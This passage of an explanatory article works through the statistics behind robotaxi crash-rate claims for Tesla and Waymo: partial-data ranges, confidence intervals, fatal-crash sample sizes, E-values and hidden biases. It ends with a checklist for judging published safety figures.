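Comparing every reported contact to police-reported human crashes is as unfair to Tesla's fleet as it was to Waymo's. Tesla's reports include a pothole hit at 5 mph and contact with an SUV at 0.40 mph, which few drivers would report to the police. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) describes two reports from June 2026 in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi. Human benchmarks also include drivers who were not at fault, so crashes like those belong in the count if they are serious enough, but light bumps do not.

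The last benchmark in the table has the opposite fault, because operators no longer have to report every scrape. If all 24 crashes caused some damage, a fair ratio for the driverless cars probably lies between 1.3 and 2.9. The ratio could be lower if many of the crashes were contacts without damage.

A better comparison would apply the insurance institute's reasonable-person test to each crash description. This was impossible for Tesla's first 14 crashes because the company had redacted the descriptions as confidential. Motorhead and EVwire could read at least some of the later descriptions.

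### A procedure for partial data

When a company publishes only totals, an analyst can still find the limits of what they imply. Tesla's driverless robotaxis serve as the example.

1. **List the unknowns.** Here they are the exact mileage, the share of reported crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and the human crash rate where the cars drove.
2. **Find a plausible range for each.** The mileage is between 1.9 and 2.0 million. The reportable share could be as low as 22%, the figure for all companies in the insurance institute's study, or as high as 100%, which means 5 to 24 crashes. Human rates in that study's four urban areas ran from 2.40 per million miles to 4.63.
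3. **Compute the ratio at both ends.** With every unknown set in the fleet's favour, the ratio is 5 ÷ (2.0 × 4.63) = 0.54. With every unknown set against it, the ratio is 24 ÷ (1.9 × 2.40) = 5.3.
4. **Report the range and its main cause.** Tesla's driverless cars could have anywhere from about half the human crash rate to five times it, before allowing for chance. The reportable share accounts for a nearly fivefold difference, the human rate for a twofold one and the mileage for only 5%.

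The fourth step also shows that reading the 24 crash descriptions would narrow the range far more than knowing the exact odometer total. At Austin's human rate of 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about seven such crashes over 2 million miles, so the fleet would match them if seven of its 24 crashes were reportable.

For Autopilot, the main unknowns are how much riskier other roads are than freeways and which version of Tesla's manual crash rate is correct. With *k* between 1.7 and 2.8, and either the original or the revised rates, the adjusted ratio ranges from 0.54 to 1.14. Cars on Autopilot with a supervising driver could therefore crash anywhere from 46% less often to 14% more often than manually driven cars on the same mix of roads.

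## Testing whether a result could be due to chance or unmeasured differences

Even with complete data, a ratio of crash rates can be wrong because of chance or because the comparison favours one side. More miles reduce the error from chance but not the bias. For the invented freeway-heavy fleet, whose true ratio is 1.2, the 95% interval around the plain ratio of 0.62 would narrow from 0.38–1.02 after 10 million miles to 0.59–0.66 after a billion.

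### The interval around a ratio

A ratio of two crash rates contains two counts, and both vary by chance. If the fleet has *a* crashes and the human drivers have *b*, the usual approximation is:

**95% interval = ratio ÷ m to ratio × m, where m = exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))**

The insurance institute's study included 64 Waymo crashes and 900,509 human-driver crashes. The first term under the square root is 1/64, or 0.0156, and the second is about 0.000001. That makes *m* 1.28 and gives the published interval of 0.25 to 0.40. The human count adds almost nothing to the uncertainty, as can be seen in the table, where the counts change but the ratio stays at 0.32.

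| Waymo crashes | Human crashes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 900,509 | 0.25–0.40 |
| 64 | 900 | 0.25–0.41 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 16 | 900,509 | 0.19–0.52 |
| 256 | 900,509 | 0.28–0.36 |

Cutting the human data a thousandfold barely changes the width of the interval, but halving that width takes four times as many fleet crashes. Waymo ran a similar test with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles and found that adding human miles beyond 100 million made no visible difference. The trillions of miles Americans drive each year are therefore not a good reason to dismiss a fleet's record.

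The approximation fails for very small counts, and a count of zero would mean dividing by zero. Waymo uses an exact method, which starts from the combined number of crashes and calculates how many the fleet would have if both groups had the same crash rate. In the institute's data, Waymo drove 0.0225% of all the miles, so its share of about 900,573 crashes would be 203, compared with the 64 it actually had.

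Both methods assume that crashes are independent. If one software fault causes a cluster of crashes across the fleet, the published interval is too narrow.

### Why fatal crashes are the hardest

In the institute's four urban areas, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or once per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would be expected to have 1.1 involvements over Waymo's 50 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found none for Waymo, but a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

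Two fatal crashes followed in 2025. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), a critical Bloomberg article, counts both in about 127 million miles of driving and notes that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Both belong in the count regardless of fault. One was a seven-car crash in San Francisco. In the other, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcycle rear-ended a Waymo that was pulling into a parking lot, and a second car then struck the rider, according to Understanding AI.

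Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its data hub's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death up to June 2026, one in the Phoenix area and two in the San Francisco Bay Area, so at most three were fatal, unless a police report is still missing.

| Period | Miles (millions) | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's fatal crashes | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
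| To December 2024 | 50 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0–3.3 |
| To September 2025 | 127 | 2.8 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.09–2.6 |
| To June 2026, if two | 271 | 6.0 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.04–1.2 |
| To June 2026, if three | 271 | 6.0 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.10–1.5 |

The number of fatal crashes is weak evidence in Waymo's favour, because a fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer 6% of the time and three or fewer 15% of the time. The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes may not hold for deaths, because at least two of the three crashes behind that figure were fatal.

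Zipper reports a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, that Waymo's rate of two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, is worse than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. But the American figure counts deaths, while Waymo's counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes, and one death can involve several vehicles. The comparable figure for human drivers is one involvement per 45 million miles, which makes Waymo's rate 29% lower instead of 26% higher, though two crashes are too few for either percentage to mean much.

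A crash count can easily include places or dates that the mileage total leaves out. On 7 August 2026, a driver in Dallas struck a pedestrian, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) and Ardary's *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (2026). The hub's 271.3 million miles end in June and exclude Dallas, so anyone who adds this crash must also add Waymo's miles in Dallas and all the miles the fleet has driven since June.

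In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and for some purposes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. The lower estimate can be reproduced by assuming one death per 80 million miles. At that rate, three deaths would be expected in 240 million miles, and the chance of seeing none would be 5%. A fleet would therefore need to drive 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Waymo has driven that far, but there has been at least one death.

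A fleet needs more miles to show a difference from human drivers if the true reduction in its crash rate is modest. The table gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, using the institute's crash rate for human drivers.

| True reduction in fatal crashes | Miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 330 million | 1.6 years |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 5.4 years |
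| 20% | 8 billion | 38 years |

At 330 million miles, a fleet could have at most two fatal crashes for its fatal crash rate to be significantly lower than that of human drivers. If Waymo had three by June 2026, it would have to reach about 400 million miles without another for the difference to be significant. Philip Koopman, cited by Zipper, estimates that clear comparisons need around 2 billion miles. That would be enough to detect a reduction of about 40% in the fatal crash rate.

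Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, concedes that the mileage is still too low for conclusions about fatal crashes alone. For now, the company cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations test known situations, so they can't reveal a kind of fatal mistake that only software makes.

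### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

For bias, the useful calculation is how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to erase the result. The plain benchmark and the standardised one are both averages of the same human crash rates, with different weights. An average can't lie outside the numbers that go into it, so both fall between the human rate in the safest slice and the rate in the riskiest. It follows that:

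**Standardised ratio ≤ plain ratio × (human rate in riskiest slice ÷ human rate in safest slice)**

The ratio of 0.32 would have to be multiplied by 3.1 to reach 1. The highest human crash rate among the institute's four cities is only 1.9 times the lowest, so no mix of those cities could raise the ratio above 0.62.

When the average human crash rate is known, the limit on the bias is tighter. The bias in a fleet's favor is largest when it drives only in the safest conditions, so it can't exceed the average rate divided by the rate in those conditions. In the San Francisco data that Chen and colleagues used, the rate of police-reported crashes was lowest from 6 to 9 a.m., at 0.66 times the average. If a fleet drove only during those hours, correcting for the bias would raise its ratio from 0.32 to 0.48.

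Nobody can list the slices of a factor that nobody has measured. Suppose instead that a hidden condition multiplies crash risk by *k* and is *g* times as common in human miles as in the fleet's. The bias is greatest when every human mile has the condition and one in *g* of the fleet's miles does. The human benchmark is then *k* times the safe rate, while the matched benchmark would be 1 + (*k* − 1) ÷ *g* times it. Dividing the two gives:

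**Largest possible bias = g × k ÷ (g + k − 1)**

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced for medical studies in 2017, is the size that *g* and *k* must both reach for this bias to explain the whole result. With *R* as one divided by the ratio:

**E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))**

For 0.32, *R* is 3.125 and the E-value is 3.125 + 2.577, or about 5.7. A hidden condition would have to make crashes 5.7 times as likely per mile and be 5.7 times as common in human driving as in Waymo's. If it were only four times as common, it would have to make crashes nearly 11 times as likely.

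| Result | Ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot against manual driving, Goodall's first adjusted figure | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| Upper limit of the institute's interval for Waymo | 0.40 | 4.4 |
| The institute's ratio for Waymo | 0.32 | 5.7 |
| Waymo's own figure for injury crashes | 0.18 | 10.6 |

An ordinary difference between roads or drivers could erase Autopilot's 10% advantage. Few single factors could erase Waymo's.

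The E-value is easy to overinterpret because it only restates the ratio. A careless study that reports a ratio of 0.32 has the same E-value, 5.7, as a careful one. The E-value also does not account for miscounted crashes or wrong mileage, and it treats all hidden differences as one factor. It is also too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the hidden condition is present in every human-driven mile. If the condition were present in half of those miles, and were 5.7 times as common in human miles as in the fleet's, it would have to multiply crash risk by about 10 to explain the ratio.

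A better test uses a specific unmeasured difference, such as speed limits. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that it is unfair to compare Waymo with human driving because its cars have mostly used streets with limits of 35 mph or less. In the institute's data, about 10% of human crashes with a known speed limit happened on streets of 25 mph or less, compared with 48% of Waymo's. No one has published the share of miles driven on those streets, so the mileage shares used here are guesses. If people drove 25% of their miles there, their crash rate would be 1.6 per million miles on those streets and 4.9 on faster ones. If Waymo also drove 70% of its miles on the slower streets, its benchmark would fall from 4.06 to 2.6 crashes per million miles, and the ratio of its crash rate to the benchmark would rise to 0.49.

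Liu's objection could therefore take away a good part of the advantage, but erasing it would require more extreme numbers. People would have to do at least 32% of their driving on slow streets, and Waymo would have to do nearly all of its driving there, even though 33 of its 64 crashes happened on faster roads.

Another test uses a negative control, an outcome that the thing under study should hardly affect. Being hit from behind is a reasonable choice, because the driver behind has most of the control. If easier roads explained Waymo's whole advantage, these crashes should have fallen about as much as the rest. They fell by 40%, while crashes in which a Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead fell by 91%. Attributing the entire 40% to easier roads, and assuming the same effect on every type of crash, would raise the overall ratio from 0.32 to 0.53. This correction is probably too large, because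 smooth braking likely prevents some rear-end hits.

Several modest biases could together erase Waymo's apparent advantage, even if none would do so alone. Counting crashes by police involvement raised the institute's ratio to about 0.41. The speed-limit guess multiplies that by 1.56, and leaving out every human crash on a wet road multiplies it by 1.05, which brings it to 0.67. Replacing the average driver with Goodall's sober and attentive one brings it to about 1.0. These adjustments all count against Waymo and leave out corrections in its favour, such as one for the late hours its cars drive. Even so, the claim that Waymo crashes less than local drivers is much better supported than the claim that it crashes less than a sober, attentive driver.

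### How independent the studies are

Teoh and colleagues argue that evidence is stronger when studies with different assumptions and weaknesses agree. The studies of Waymo's driverless cars all found differences in the same direction, though their ratios measure different outcomes.

| Study | Fleet's crashes | Human data | Miles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Researchers' reading of crash descriptions | Police reports | Waymo's | 0.32 |
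| Kusano and colleagues, first 7.1 million miles | Crashes with a police report | Police reports | Waymo's | 0.45 |
| Waymo's hub, injury crashes | Federal crash reports | Police reports, raised for unreported crashes | Waymo's | 0.18 |
| Swiss Re and Waymo, property damage | Liability claims | Liability claims | Waymo's | 0.12 |

The ways of counting crashes are fairly independent. An error in reading crash descriptions or a gap in police records would not affect insurance claims, which other drivers file. But every row uses Waymo's own mileage. If Waymo overstated it, every ratio would be too low, and the agreement between the ratios would not reveal the error.

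For overstated mileage to bring the institute's ratio up to 1, Waymo's cars would have to have driven 16 million miles instead of 50 million. As a rough check, the company recalled 3,791 cars in 2026 and reported more than 4 million miles a week, or about 150 miles a day for each car. That is plausible for a taxi, while a third of it would be very little for a busy service. A second check, which doesn't use mileage, is to compare striking and struck vehicles. This gave 0.15 in the institute's data, though only for rear-end crashes.

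Waymo's staff also worked on both the police-report and insurance studies. The institute is independent of Waymo, but its researchers Teoh and Kidd wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo's researchers, so the two groups share some ideas about method.

Journalists' reviews of the crash reports add less independent evidence than they seem to. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The reviewers found only four with mixed or unclear fault, besides a few in which the Waymo had stopped in a bad place. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reached a similar conclusion about an earlier six months. Both reviews relied largely on Waymo's own descriptions, and neither measured crashes per mile.

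Voluntary disclosure also affects which companies researchers can study. A company with a poor safety record has less reason to release its mileage, so the published evidence probably makes the industry look safer than it is.

### Objections from independent researchers

Liu also told Zipper that there was no unbiased, transparent analysis and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes crash and location datasets. The institute's study, published six months after the article, addresses part of the complaint. Liu also asked for experiments under controlled weather and road conditions, which would deal with confounding better than any reweighting, but these have not been done.

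Koopman and Liu doubt that crash records from old software provide much evidence about the current version. Koopman would "reset the odometer" after each major update. This is practical for injury crashes. If the new version's rate were about 80% below the human benchmark of 3.77 per million miles, about 2 million miles would usually be enough to show that it was below the benchmark, and Waymo drives that far in half a week. For fatal crashes, each reset would require another 330 million miles or more.

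Koopman expects robotaxis to do a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis, even if they drive no better, because they carry fewer people. In California, robotaxis are empty for about half their miles. If they carry one person for the other half, they average 0.5 occupants, while a taxi that carries only its driver for half its miles and one passenger as well for the other half averages 1.5. The argument is sound for people inside the car, but the airbag results limit how much of Waymo's advantage empty cars can explain.

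Liu suspects that passengers who trust the car will skip their seat belts, which would make crashes deadlier. In the institute's data, 5 of the 33 occupied Waymo cars had someone unbelted. Any extra injuries from not wearing seat belts are already in the injury counts, but there are too few deaths to show the effect on fatalities.

Cummings objects that safety claims mean little without information about the remote staff who help the cars. Waymo cites an audit in which TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, found that Waymo's remote assistance met industry standards. The audit does not show how many crashes the staff prevent.

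Koopman argues that deaths per person matter more than deaths per mile, because cheap and pleasant robotaxis could increase driving. Waymo answers that its service would have to raise total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, but that arithmetic is wrong. With an injury-crash ratio of 0.18, the service adds crashes only if fewer than 18% of its miles replace human driving of average risk. If its cars are empty for half their miles, at least 36% of the passenger miles would have to replace private car trips to avoid adding crashes. Miles that passengers would otherwise have walked or traveled by train don't count toward that share.

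### Questions to ask of a published figure

Waymo says the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist is becoming an international standard, and the company's researchers have graded their own 2025 study against it. These questions condense the checklist's main concerns and the tests above.

1. **Who supplied the crashes, the miles and the analysis?** One company may have supplied all three.
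2. **Do both sides count the same thing?** Look for vehicles against vehicles, the same threshold of damage or injury, and a stated correction for unreported crashes.
3. **Do the human miles match the fleet's?** Check places, road types, hours and years, and whether the fleet stops in bad weather.
4. **Which fleet is it?** Supervised and driverless driving need separate crashes and separate miles, and old software may dominate a lifetime total.
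5. **Which human drivers are in the benchmark?** The average driver, a sober driver and a taxi driver answer different questions.
6. **How many crashes did the fleet have?** With fewer than about ten, one more or one fewer changes the result noticeably.
7. **Did the researchers choose the outcome before they saw the data?** Among 20 comparisons with no true difference, one will look significant by luck on average.
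8. **What would erase the result?** A ratio near 0.9 needs only a small hidden difference, while one near 0.3 needs a large one or several in the same direction.
9. **Can an outsider repeat the calculation?** That takes the individual crashes and the miles by place, and ideally by hour.
10. **Does the headline go further than the data?** A result for injury crashes on city streets does not cover deaths, freeways, snow or another company's cars.
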